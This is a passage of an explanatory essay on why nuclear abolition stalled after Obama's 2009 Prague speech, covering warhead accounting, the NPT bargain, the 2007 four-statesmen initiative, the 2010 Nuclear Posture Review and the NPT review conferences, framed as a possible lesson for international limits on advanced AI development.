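# Why nuclear abolition stalled after Obama's 2009 Prague speech, and what that means for a coalition to restrain AI

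## Nuclear arsenals, the treaties that limit them and the promise to disarm

Nuclear abolition, or nuclear zero, is the elimination of all nuclear weapons by all states. For decades it was mainly a cause of the peace movement. Between 2007 and 2010 it became official policy in the United States, and President Barack Obama committed his country to it in a speech in Prague in April 2009. The one treaty to come out of those years was New START, which limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It expired in February 2026 and nothing replaced it. By then all nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) were renewing their arsenals, and several were enlarging them. The reasons for the failure also bear on a newer proposal that states agree to slow or limit the development of the most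 capable AI systems.

### Counting warheads

A count of a country's nuclear warheads is hard to interpret without knowing which ones it includes. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally for the Federation of American Scientists, sort warheads by how close they are to use. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with the aircraft that would carry them. Reserve warheads are in storage. Together these make up the stockpile, which is everything the military could use. Retired warheads are no longer in the stockpile but stay largely intact, often for years, until technicians dismantle them. The total inventory is the stockpile plus these retired warheads.

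The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) further divides the stockpile into active and inactive warheads. Active warheads are fitted with bottles of tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion and needs regular replacement. Inactive warheads are kept in a depot without them. The United States also still stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from warheads it has dismantled.

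Warheads are also classed by range. Strategic warheads travel on intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. Non-strategic, or tactical, warheads have shorter ranges and were meant for use in a regional war. Treaties have dealt almost entirely with deployed strategic warheads. As Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, arms control agreements have traditionally not covered stored or shorter-range warheads and have not required anyone to destroy a warhead. A government can therefore comply by moving warheads from missiles into storage, and it can later put them back, a step known as upload. According to Kile, Fedchenko and Kristensen (2008), in *World nuclear forces, 2008*, the United States planned to keep several hundred extra warheads in storage for possible upload to its land-based missiles.

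These categories explain how the world total can fall while usable forces grow. Suppose a state dismantles 300 retired warheads and adds 100 new ones to its stockpile. Its total inventory falls by 200, but its military has 100 more weapons. Something like this is now happening worldwide. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026 and still declining, but only because Russia and the United States were dismantling retired warheads. Military stockpiles held 9,745, about 130 more than a year earlier, although part of that rise reflects a new assessment of Russian forces.

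Conversely, a stockpile can shrink greatly while hardly any warheads are dismantled. In December 2007 the White House announced that it would cut the American stockpile to nearly half its 2001 level by the end of that month, five years ahead of schedule. Hans Kristensen, in *White House Announces (Secret) Nuclear Weapons Cuts*, called this a form of bookkeeping. Ownership of the warheads passed from the Department of Defense to the Department of Energy, which had nowhere to put them, so most stayed at their bases. The plan was to finish dismantling them in 2023. In September of that year about 2,000 retired warheads were still waiting to be dismantled, though more had been retired in the meantime.

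### From the Cold War peak to 2007

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 40,000. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts that peak at over 40,700 and TIME at 40,159. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate the world total that year at 70,300.

Most of the decline since then came in the 1990s. The American stockpile fell from 21,392 in 1990 to 10,577 in 2000, including a drop of 5,300 in the year to September 1992. Much of this decline did not result from negotiated limits on warheads. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew most American tactical weapons on his own authority, and Moscow responded with similar steps.

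By September 2007 the United States had 5,709 warheads in its stockpile. There is no official number for Russia, but the Federation of American Scientists (2007) estimated that it had about 15,000 warheads at the start of that year, some 5,600 of them operational and the rest in reserve or awaiting dismantlement. Kile and colleagues' estimates for January 2008 allow a closer comparison.

| Warheads, January 2008 (approximate) | United States | Russia |
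|---|---|---|
| Operational, strategic | 3,575 | 3,113 |
| Operational, non-strategic | 500 | 2,076 |
| In reserve | 1,260 | 8,800, including retired |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 5,100 | (in the figure above) |
| Total inventory | 10,400 | 14,000 |

Such estimates can be far off. Just before the December 2007 announcement, Kristensen and a colleague put the American stockpile at about 9,900, but figures the government later declassified show it had already fallen to 7,853 by September 2006. Nobody can check the Russian estimates in the same way.

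Two treaties governed these forces in 2007. START, signed in 1991, limited strategic weapons and gave each side the right to inspect the other's. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 capped deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 for 2012 but had no inspections of its own. START was due to expire in 2009, and neither government seemed inclined to extend it. The Federation of American Scientists expected that without START, Russia would have roughly 2,210 deployed strategic warheads in 2015 instead of 2,040, because it could then put several warheads on a missile that carried one. Losing START's inspections was arguably a bigger worry than this modest increase.

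### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The promise to disarm predates all of these cuts. It is part of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which dates from 1968 and took effect in 1970. The treaty has 191 parties and defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China meet that definition, and no other state ever can. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

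UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* sets out the treaty's central exchange (UNODA is the United Nations disarmament office). The five recognised nuclear-weapon states undertake not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. The rest undertake not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and get a promise of negotiations in Article VI. Each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race "at an early date" and to bring about nuclear disarmament. The parties also promise to negotiate a treaty on "general and complete disarmament", which would cover conventional forces as well.

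How much this obliges the five to do has long been disputed. Roscini, in *On Certain Legal Issues Arising from Article VI of the Treaty*, calls it perhaps the NPT's most ambiguous provision and notes that the nuclear powers resisted having a disarmament clause at all. On a narrow reading, they must negotiate but need not reach any particular result. The words "at an early date" apply to ending the arms race and not clearly to disarmament. Because the article also mentions general disarmament, a nuclear power can argue that eliminating its nuclear weapons must wait for a more peaceful world. The International Court of Justice read the duty more strictly in a non-binding advisory opinion of July 1996, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials cites. The judges held unanimously that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as conduct them.

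The two halves of the bargain also differ in enforcement. Inspectors visit the states that gave up the bomb, but nobody inspects compliance with Article VI, which sets no deadline or warhead limit. The states without nuclear weapons once had leverage because the treaty's parties had to decide after twenty-five years whether to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. Those states can still leave at three months' notice, but few would gain from doing so.

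Every five years, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold a review conference to examine whether they are keeping the treaty's promises, reaffirm earlier decisions and agree on next steps (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). A successful conference produces a document that does not bind governments as a treaty does, but that other governments will quote for years. Because the parties work by consensus, a single government can block the document, as the United States did in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. A failed conference can also have effects. In *The Struggle for Abolition*, a history of disarmament diplomacy since the 1960s, Egeland (2025) finds that new institutions have typically followed a crisis of legitimacy in the nuclear order.

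### Tests, allies and modernisation

The NPT's preamble recalls the earlier aim of ending nuclear testing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids every nuclear test explosion, however small. Such a ban slows the arms race because a military will hesitate to rely on a radically new design that it cannot test. The CTBT has never entered into force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A worldwide network of stations nonetheless monitors for nuclear tests.

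Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to defend its allies, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The United States makes this promise to NATO members, Japan, South Korea and others. In January 2008 it kept about 350 nuclear bombs at airbases in six NATO countries, and the air forces of some of those countries trained to drop them. Cuts to the American arsenal therefore affect allies that have no warheads of their own. Many of these allies support disarmament in principle but worry about any particular step towards it. The US government takes their worry seriously partly because an ally that stopped believing the promise might build its own nuclear weapons.

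Modernisation means replacing or extending the life of warheads, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them, and the factories that produce them. Weapons age, so any state that keeps them must do some of this, but Kristensen and Korda argue that current programmes go far beyond upkeep. They give several motives, from lobbying to the lack of treaties, and think the most important may be each state's wish for a force that could survive a first strike and hit back. Modernisation was well under way before Obama took office. In 2007 the United States was preparing to refurbish about 2,000 submarine warheads by 2021, with a new fuse that would let them threaten hardened targets. At the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians also dismantle retired warheads, work on warheads that the military meant to keep had priority, which is one reason so many retired ones were waiting to be dismantled.

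### Reducing, eliminating and outlawing

People use the word "disarmament" for different aims. One is arms control, which reduces arsenals without eliminating them. A government can pursue it while intending to rely on nuclear deterrence for ever. The United States cut its stockpile by more than four fifths between 1967 and 2007 without deciding to give up deterrence.

Eliminating nuclear weapons requires far more than limiting them, because every nuclear-armed state has to give up its last warhead and the others have to be able to verify that it has. Verification matters more as arsenals shrink, because ten hidden warheads would make little difference against a rival with 5,000 but could be decisive against a rival with none.

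The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) makes possession illegal for the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty has not removed any warheads.

American and Soviet leaders had discussed elimination once before. In January 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, sent President Ronald Reagan a plan to abolish nuclear weapons in stages by 2000, according to the Nuclear Museum. The two men met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. Reagan's final offer, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), was that both sides would keep for ten years to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement restricting missile defences. They would halve their strategic arms in the first five years and, as Reagan explained in a speech the next day, scrap all remaining offensive ballistic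 missiles in the next five. In conversation they went further and came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within a decade, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *President Reagan Answers Questions about the Iceland Summit*. The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's project for a shield against missiles. Gorbachev wanted to confine it to the laboratory for ten years, since even an imperfect shield becomes valuable once the other side has few missiles left, and Reagan refused. NATO governments, which counted on American nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, were dismayed that Reagan had made such a proposal, according to the encyclopedia entry *Reykjavik Summit* (2018). The summit produced no agreement, but it prepared the way for the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of shorter-range missiles.

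### What it means to say that abolition stalled

After New START was signed in 2010, the United States and Russia negotiated no further cuts, though governments kept elimination as their stated aim. Article VI of the NPT still binds its parties. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference failed for the third time running to agree on a document, but its president, Do Hung Viet, said the delegations shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) found strong rhetorical support for the treaty but weak follow-through. Dismantling continued, and the United States kept reducing its stockpile for some years by its own choice, so the world total of warheads does not show the stall.

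## Four former officials call for a world without nuclear weapons, 2007–2008

On 4 January 2007 the *Wall Street Journal* published *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, an article by four men who had spent much of their careers managing American nuclear weapons. George Shultz had been Ronald Reagan's secretary of state and went with him to Reykjavik. Henry Kissinger had held the same office under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. William Perry had been Bill Clinton's secretary of defense, and Sam Nunn, a former Democratic senator from Georgia, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. The four asked the United States to make abolition its goal and start working towards it at once.

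Peace campaigners had been calling for abolition since the 1940s. One of them, Krieger (2007), in *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, was amazed less by the article's proposal than by who was making it. The subject had long been close to taboo in the foreign policy establishment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). Robbins recalls in *Thinking the Unthinkable* that after Reykjavik the former defense secretary James Schlesinger accused even President Reagan of "casual utopianism". It was hard to accuse Kissinger of that. Because two of the four were Republicans and two were Democrats, a politician of either party could now cite someone from his own party when endorsing abolition.

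The article grew out of a conference at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, which Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell had organised to reconsider what Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed twenty years earlier. Drell and sixteen other participants endorsed the article.

### From deterrence to zero

The four granted that nuclear weapons had been essential during the Cold War because they let each superpower deter the other. But that standoff was over, and more states were acquiring the bomb or coming close. North Korea had tested a device three months earlier, and Iran was refusing to stop enriching uranium.

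Deterrence gets harder as the number of nuclear-armed states grows. Two states have one relationship to keep stable, but nine have 36. Most of these are not hostile, but each hostile one can break down separately. The four added that newcomers lack the safeguards against accidents and unauthorised launches that the United States and the Soviet Union had built over decades, partly by learning from mistakes that happened not to be fatal. They also worried about terrorists, because a nuclear power has nothing to retaliate against when a group has no territory. They concluded that relying on nuclear weapons was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective".

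These premises support guarding nuclear weapons better and relying on them less, but they don't by themselves justify eliminating them. A government alarmed by North Korea's bomb might decide to keep its own. To argue for zero, the four turned to the NPT. They wrote that states without nuclear weapons increasingly doubted that the nuclear powers meant to honour their commitment under the treaty to disarm. They argued that if those powers worked together toward abolition, it would strengthen the effort to stop North Korea and Iran. Their case for zero rather than a smaller arsenal therefore rests largely on a judgement about how other governments would respond.

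### The steps, and how they changed in a year

The 2007 article listed eight steps. A second conference followed that October, and in January 2008 Shultz, Kissinger and colleagues published *Toward a Nuclear-Free World*, which gave a revised list of eight steps and several topics for wider negotiation.

| Subject | January 2007 | January 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch readiness | Change the Cold War posture to increase warning time | Increase warning and decision time; later, add physical barriers to launch |
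| Size of arsenals | Substantial cuts by every nuclear-armed state | Extend START's inspections and finish the cuts agreed in 2002; then negotiate deeper US-Russian cuts |
| Short-range weapons | Eliminate those designed for forward deployment | Start talks on consolidating them, as a first step towards elimination |
| Test ban | Work with the Senate to ratify the CTBT | Begin with a bipartisan review of monitoring and warhead reliability |
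| Nuclear material | Secure all stocks, control enrichment, end production for weapons | Speed up security work; pursue the other two aims in wider talks |
| NPT inspections | Not among the steps | Require all parties to accept stricter inspections |
| War plans and missile defence | Not among the steps | Discard plans for massive attack; cooperate with Russia on missile defence |
| Regional conflicts | Redouble efforts to resolve them | Not among the steps |

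The second list is more practical and more cautious. It consists mostly of steps that the United States and Russia, with close to 95% of the world's warheads, could begin that year without waiting for anyone else. Other nuclear powers would become involved as the reductions proceeded, though the four did not explain what would bring them in. They warned that a failure to ease tensions over missile defence would make wider nuclear cooperation much harder. They also had a recent example of the danger of accidents from August 2007, when the US Air Force unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country and nobody noticed for 36 hours that the warheads were missing.

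Gorbachev had already replied to the first article, on 31 January 2007, in *The Nuclear Threat* (Gorbachev, 2007). He supported the four but blamed political leaders for wasting the opportunity offered by the end of the Cold War. He pointed to the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the unratified test ban and military doctrines, first American and then Russian, that again treated nuclear weapons as usable in war. He proposed that the nuclear powers ratify the CTBT and take their weapons off high alert, and that in return states with civilian nuclear programmes give up any part of them that had a military use.

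### Whether the vision and the steps need each other

The four argued that other governments would not see the steps as fair or urgent without the goal of abolition, and that nobody would believe in that goal without the steps.

Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, developed this argument in Washington on 25 June 2007, in a speech that Butler (2007) reproduced in *UK Foreign Policy emphasizes Disarmament while MoD presses ahead with Renewing Trident*. She doubted that William Wilberforce would have inspired the same fervour if he had set out to regulate the slave trade instead of abolishing it. If nuclear weapons were going to exist for ever, she asked, why would anyone care how many there were? She did not believe "for a second" that British or American cuts would sway Iran or North Korea. The cuts were meant to win over the moderate majority of states, whose support the nuclear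 powers needed to put pressure on those two countries.

Beckett later told the European Leadership Network that she was the first serving foreign secretary of a nuclear-weapon state to speak openly for this goal. Her speech also showed that a government could endorse the goal while keeping its nuclear weapons. Britain had just decided to keep its nuclear force beyond the 2020s, though with 20% fewer operationally available warheads. Beckett saw no contradiction, because she thought abolition would require a far more secure world, and she doubted that abolition would come in her lifetime.

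Both Presidents Bush reduced the arsenal sharply without making abolition their policy, which counts against a strong version of the argument. But a president could order those cuts on his own. The argument is more plausible for steps that need the consent of many governments, such as stricter inspections or control of enrichment, because those governments will ask whether the burden is fair.

If the goal of abolition and the steps toward it support each other, a delay in the steps makes the goal less credible, which makes the next steps harder. An ambitious goal can also lose votes. A senator might accept a test ban as a way to preserve America's technical lead but reject the same treaty as a step toward disarmament. The years after Obama's Prague speech tested whether the goal could help get the steps adopted.

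### The case that abolition was a fantasy

Harold Brown and John Deutch replied in the *Wall Street Journal* on 19 November 2007, calling nuclear disarmament a fantasy. Brown had been Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, and Deutch had been Perry's deputy at the Pentagon and then director of the CIA. Both had served Democratic presidents, so the disagreement did not follow party lines.

Brown and Deutch mainly argued that states seek nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons will make them safer, and that an American promise to disarm one day does not change that belief. In a passage that the blog The Glittering Eye reproduced, they granted that a test ban, deep cuts and an end to the production of bomb material might have other merits, but said none of these would persuade North Korea, Iran, India, Pakistan or Israel to give up their programmes. They also argued that aiming at zero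 would put at risk the contribution that deterrence still made to American security. They did think the United States could safely go well below its existing stockpile, to the lowest number that deterrence required.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Rebuttal to Brown and Deutch Op-Ed in the Wall Street Journal* pointed out that if the American arsenal stops Japan and South Korea from building their own bombs, as its supporters usually say, then American nuclear policy does affect what other states decide. The rebuttal also considered a hypothetical China that had given up its weapons and then told North Korea to do the same. That advice would surely carry more weight than it did from a China that kept them. The size and security of state arsenals also mattered for nuclear terrorism, because terrorists' most likely way to get a bomb was to steal one, or the material for one, from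 a state's weapons programme.

Brown and Deutch were probably right that American policy would not "directly" influence the states they named, and Beckett had conceded much the same about Iran and North Korea five months earlier. But the case for abolition depended on an indirect effect, through the governments whose cooperation makes sanctions and inspections work. Neither side offered much evidence of how large that effect was.

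The four never answered Brown and Deutch by name. In January 2008 they compared abolition to the top of a very tall mountain that nobody could yet see. They wrote that staying put or sliding further down was too dangerous, though it was tempting to say "we can't get there from here". They proposed climbing to a point from which the summit would be easier to see. This is a good reason to take the early steps, which Brown and Deutch might partly have accepted, but it does not show that abolition is achievable.

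### Presidential candidates and a campaign with a deadline

By January 2008 the four could list fourteen other former secretaries of state, secretaries of defense and national security advisers who had expressed general support, including Colin Powell, James Baker and Madeleine Albright. Retired leaders abroad published similar articles. *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons*, a booklet of the first four articles by Shultz, Perry and their colleagues, lists pieces from thirteen countries, including Russia, Britain and France, but none from China, India, Pakistan or Israel.

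Both main candidates in the 2008 presidential election adopted the goal. At DePaul University in Chicago on 2 October 2007, Barack Obama promised to say as president that "America seeks a world in which there are no nuclear weapons" (Physics Today, *Barack Obama on nuclear weapons*), though he ruled out disarming unilaterally. His campaign billed the speech as a challenge to conventional Washington thinking (Obama Campaign, *On Fifth Anniversary of Speech Opposing Iraq War*, 2007), even though Kissinger backed the proposal. After the election, Obama made clear that he supported the four men's initiative, according to Andreasen's *A Joint Enterprise* (2009). His opponent, McCain, recalled Reagan's dream of banishing nuclear weapons and said in May 2008, "That is my dream, too." He called it "a distant and difficult goal".

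Both candidates favoured abolishing nuclear weapons, so the election did not test how much opposition abolition would meet. Neither had set a date for abolition or said what the United States would give up to achieve it.

A new campaign, Global Zero, did want a deadline for abolition. Bruce Blair, a nuclear weapons expert who had endorsed the four men's second article, founded it with Matt Brown. Sleight (2023), in *Remarks for the inaugural Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture*, describes their idea as combining work inside governments with a public movement. One hundred political, military, business and civic leaders launched the campaign in Paris on 9 December 2008. In its launch statement, Global Zero (2008) called for a binding, verifiable agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons by a fixed date, which vanden Heuvel (2008) reported as 20 to 25 years away. Russia and the United States would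 make deep cuts first. The other nuclear powers would then join them in phased reductions to zero, with verification and international management of nuclear fuel.

The campaign also released a poll of 21 countries, in which 76% of respondents favoured an agreement to eliminate nuclear weapons on a timetable. Support was 77% in the United States, 69% in Russia and 83% in China. But the question stated that all countries would be monitored, and whether monitoring could work was one of the main points in dispute. The poll also does not show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

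### The later articles

In their third article, "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent" (January 2010), the four men now asked for more money for the three national laboratories that design and maintain American warheads. The laboratories' science and engineering budgets had fallen sharply over five years. The four cited JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on defence. JASON had found that existing warheads could last for decades more with no expected loss of confidence in them, but it worried that the laboratories were losing the expertise to look after them. The four argued that confidence in each weapon matters more when there are fewer of them, and that a disarmed world would need the same expertise to detect cheating.

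Some on the left saw this as a betrayal. BondGraham, in *Four Horsemen Call for Nuclear Weapons Surge*, took it as proof that the four had always wanted a nuclear-armed America. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the series, since they had never proposed that America disarm while others stayed armed. But their emphasis had changed, as they had not mentioned the laboratories in 2007.

In March 2011 the four wrote that nuclear deterrence had prevented only the most catastrophic scenarios. It had not kept Soviet troops out of Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan. But they also accepted "an inherent limit" to American and Russian cuts if other nuclear states built up their arsenals or new ones emerged. This partly reversed their 2007 argument that disarmament would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because that spread was now a reason disarmament might have to stop.

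Two years later, *Next Steps in Reducing Nuclear Risks*, again by Kissinger, Shultz, Perry and Nunn, repeated the warning and set three conditions for going below the New START limits: strict reciprocity, demonstrable verification and stable long-term funding for the American arsenal. Elimination was still the ultimate aim, but most of the article dealt with reducing risk. The clearest progress it reported was in securing bomb material, which 28 countries held, down from more than 40 ten years earlier. Governments had a strong reason to secure the material whether or not they believed in abolition, because doing so kept it from terrorists.

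Shultz, Perry and Nunn wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* again in April 2019, without Kissinger, who had by then begun writing about artificial intelligence. They warned that the United States and Russia could start a nuclear war by mistake or miscalculation, and they urged the two governments to start talking again.

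## Obama's Prague speech and abolition as official policy, 2009–2010

Obama spoke in Prague on 5 April 2009, less than eleven weeks after becoming president. That morning North Korea had launched a type of rocket that could serve as a long-range missile. According to *Obama outlines goal of nuke free world* (Loven, 2009), the launch upstaged the speech. Obama cited the launch as proof that the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons needed strengthening. Much of his administration's nuclear diplomacy over the next fourteen months followed the promises he made that day.

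### The goal and its qualifications

In the central passage of *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic* (Obama, 2009), the official text of the speech, Obama declared "America's commitment to seek the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons". He had promised during the campaign to say roughly this. He gave much the same practical reasons as Shultz and his colleagues, and added that the United States had a moral responsibility to act because it was the only country that had used a nuclear weapon.

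He then qualified the commitment in two ways. He said abolition would take patience and might not come in his lifetime (he was 47). He also said that as long as nuclear weapons existed, the United States would keep a "safe, secure, and effective arsenal" to deter adversaries and defend its allies, including the Czech Republic.

Obama put abolition beyond his own lifetime, which ruled out the kind of deadline Global Zero had called for four months earlier. Without a date, nobody could show that he or a later president was behind schedule. His promise to keep an effective arsenal until other states disarmed meant that the United States would not give up its last weapons before they did. Any nuclear power can adopt the same rule, and if all of them do, none will go to zero first. The rule allows deep cuts, since a small arsenal can also be effective, but it commits the United States to paying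 for nuclear weapons for as long as any other state has them.

### What Obama pledged to do

The concrete pledges differed greatly in how many other people had to agree to them.

| Pledge | Deadline | Whose agreement it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the role of nuclear weapons in American strategy | None | The president's own |
| Negotiate a new arms reduction treaty with Russia | End of 2009 | Russia's, then two thirds of the US Senate |
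| Ratify the CTBT | None, but "immediately and aggressively" | Two thirds of the Senate; eight other states for the treaty to enter into force |
| Negotiate a treaty ending production of fissile material for weapons | None | Every member of the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus |
| Strengthen the NPT | None | The treaty's parties, also by consensus |
| Secure all vulnerable nuclear material | Four years | Each state that held such material |
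| Host a summit on nuclear security | One year | The governments invited |

Fissile material is the highly enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, so a ban on producing it would limit how many bombs anyone could build. To strengthen the NPT, Obama wanted more money and authority for inspectors and "real and immediate consequences" for states that broke the treaty or left it without cause. He also proposed an international fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel, so that countries would not need to enrich uranium themselves.

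Obama meant the treaty with Russia to lead to further cuts that would eventually include all the nuclear powers. But in the same speech he said the United States would go ahead with a missile defence system in Europe as long as the threat from Iran lasted and the system was proven and cost-effective. Shultz and his colleagues had warned a year earlier that missile defence could hinder cooperation with Russia.

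### The Security Council and the Nobel Prize

On 24 September 2009 Obama took the goal to the United Nations, where he chaired a Security Council meeting at which thirteen other heads of state and government spoke. According to the White House, it was the fifth Council summit in 63 years and the first chaired by an American president. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, reprinted in full in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). Its members resolved "to create the conditions for a world without nuclear weapons", in a way that promoted stability and left no state less secure.

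The phrase about conditions is weaker than a promise to disarm, because a government can always say that the conditions do not yet exist. Only a few of the resolution's 29 numbered paragraphs deal with disarmament. One largely repeats Article VI of the NPT, and others call on states to ratify the CTBT and negotiate a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. Most of the rest concern inspections, export controls and the security of nuclear material. The Council "calls upon" states to pursue disarmament but "demands" that states already in breach of its earlier resolutions comply with them. It did not name those states, but it meant Iran and North Korea. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Nunn helped to found, concluded that the text clearly favoured non-proliferation and gave mixed signals about Obama's intentions.

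The leaders' speeches showed that they understood the same goal differently. President Hu Jintao of China said that the states with the largest arsenals should reduce first and the smaller nuclear powers should follow. President Nicolas Sarkozy of France spoke mostly about Iran and North Korea and wanted sanctions. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, said that some countries wanted nuclear weapons only because others had them. Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that in more than 90 states his inspectors had either no authority or too little to detect secret nuclear work.

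Two weeks later the Norwegian Nobel Committee awarded Obama the Peace Prize, attaching special importance to his vision of, and work for, a world without nuclear weapons. He had been in office for less than nine months and had not yet signed an arms control treaty, so the committee was mostly rewarding a change of direction. Obama said he did not feel he deserved to be in the company of earlier winners and would treat the prize as a call to action.

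### The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review

A Nuclear Posture Review sets out what an American administration's nuclear weapons are for and what forces it needs. Obama's was released on 6 April 2010, and *Statement on the Release of the Nuclear Posture Review* (Obama, 2010) linked it directly to the Prague agenda. The review gave him a chance to keep the one pledge that didn't need anyone else's consent.

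The Obama administration wrote that the "fundamental role" of American nuclear weapons was to deter nuclear attack on the United States, its allies and its partners. George W. Bush's administration had reportedly described a much broader role in 2001, including deterrence of large conventional forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Review Shifts Threat Focus*. Many advocates of disarmament had wanted Obama's administration to say "sole purpose" instead. If a weapon's only purpose is to deter nuclear attack, there is no reason to use it against an enemy who has attacked with tanks or nerve gas, whereas a "fundamental" role allows for other roles. The administration made sole purpose a future objective, which it would work toward by strengthening conventional forces, and did not promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It said only that it would consider using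 them in "extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests.

The 2010 Nuclear Posture Review promised more firmly that the United States would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states without them that belonged to the NPT and kept their non-proliferation obligations. Earlier versions of this pledge, known as a negative security assurance, had made an exception for a state that attacked alongside a nuclear power. The new version dropped the exception. If a state covered by the pledge attacked an American ally with chemical weapons, the United States would respond with devastating conventional force and hold its leaders personally responsible.

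The pledge did not cover the nuclear-armed states, or Iran, North Korea and possibly Syria, which American officials considered in breach of their obligations. The exclusion was meant partly as an incentive for Iran, which could gain the pledge's protection by returning to compliance. The Federation of American Scientists thought most of the change Obama had promised might come in such regional cases. Planning for war with Russia and China still largely determined the size and character of the American nuclear force, so the new wording by itself removed few weapons.

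### The nuclear security summits

Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010. Four days later, leaders and senior officials from 47 countries met in Washington for the first Nuclear Security Summit. They endorsed the goal, set in the Prague speech and later adopted in Resolution 1887, of securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. India, Pakistan and Israel took part, although they had never joined the NPT.

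The summit's communiqué was not legally binding. The promises that governments made individually were more useful. Ukraine, for example, agreed to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left the country in March 2012. These promises did not require consensus, so a reluctant government could do little to stop the others, and no government had to weigh its concessions against a rival's. More summits followed in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016, the last without Russia.

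The summits dealt mainly with civilian nuclear material, while most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military hands. They made theft less likely without asking any nuclear power to give up a weapon.

### The 64-point plan of the NPT conference

The parties to the NPT met in New York from 3 to 28 May 2010. Their previous conference, in 2005, had ended in acrimony and without an agreed document. This time they adopted one with 64 actions, an outcome that VERTIC's *Verification implications of the 2010 NPT review* (2010) described as some success. But the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) points out that only the conclusions and recommendations had consensus support. The section reviewing how well states had complied with the treaty gave the conference president's view, because the parties could not agree on one.

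The *2010 NPT Review Conference 64-point Action Plan*, which Australia's foreign ministry reproduces, has 22 actions on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on peaceful nuclear energy. All parties committed to policies compatible with a world without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers undertook to ratify the CTBT "with all expediency" and to reduce and ultimately eliminate "all types of nuclear weapons, deployed and non-deployed", including the stored and short-range warheads that treaties had traditionally left out.

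None of the disarmament actions set a deadline for eliminating warheads. The closest they came was a request that the nuclear powers report on their progress in 2014, so that the next conference could review it in 2015. The non-proliferation actions were also weak. The conference only encouraged states to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including at short notice.

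Much of this was familiar, since the nuclear powers had already given an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals at the 2000 conference. Rebecca Johnson of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons said in IPS's *U.N. Nuke Meet Ends with Good Intentions and Empty Promises* (2010) that reaffirming old commitments that governments had failed to honour was not enough. Still, the James Martin Center found that the actions on disarmament departed further from earlier outcomes than the actions on the treaty's other subjects did.

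### Whether American disarmament helps to stop proliferation

In the posture review, the administration argued that steps towards disarmament would win other governments' help against proliferation. In 2007 Beckett had made this argument and Brown and Deutch had disputed it. For this to work, American steps have to persuade other states that the NPT is fairer than they had thought. Those states then have to accept stricter inspections, export rules or sanctions, and these measures have to stop somebody from getting the bomb.

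The evidence is strongest for the beginning of the chain. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, collected much of it in testimony for a 2012 hearing, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nonproliferation and Disarmament* (2013). He relied partly on Harald Müller, a scholar who was in the German delegation at the 2010 conference and analysed the speeches there. Almost all the states in Müller's survey praised New START, two thirds praised the security summit and a third praised the posture review. Only Iran and Cuba criticised Obama's initiatives.

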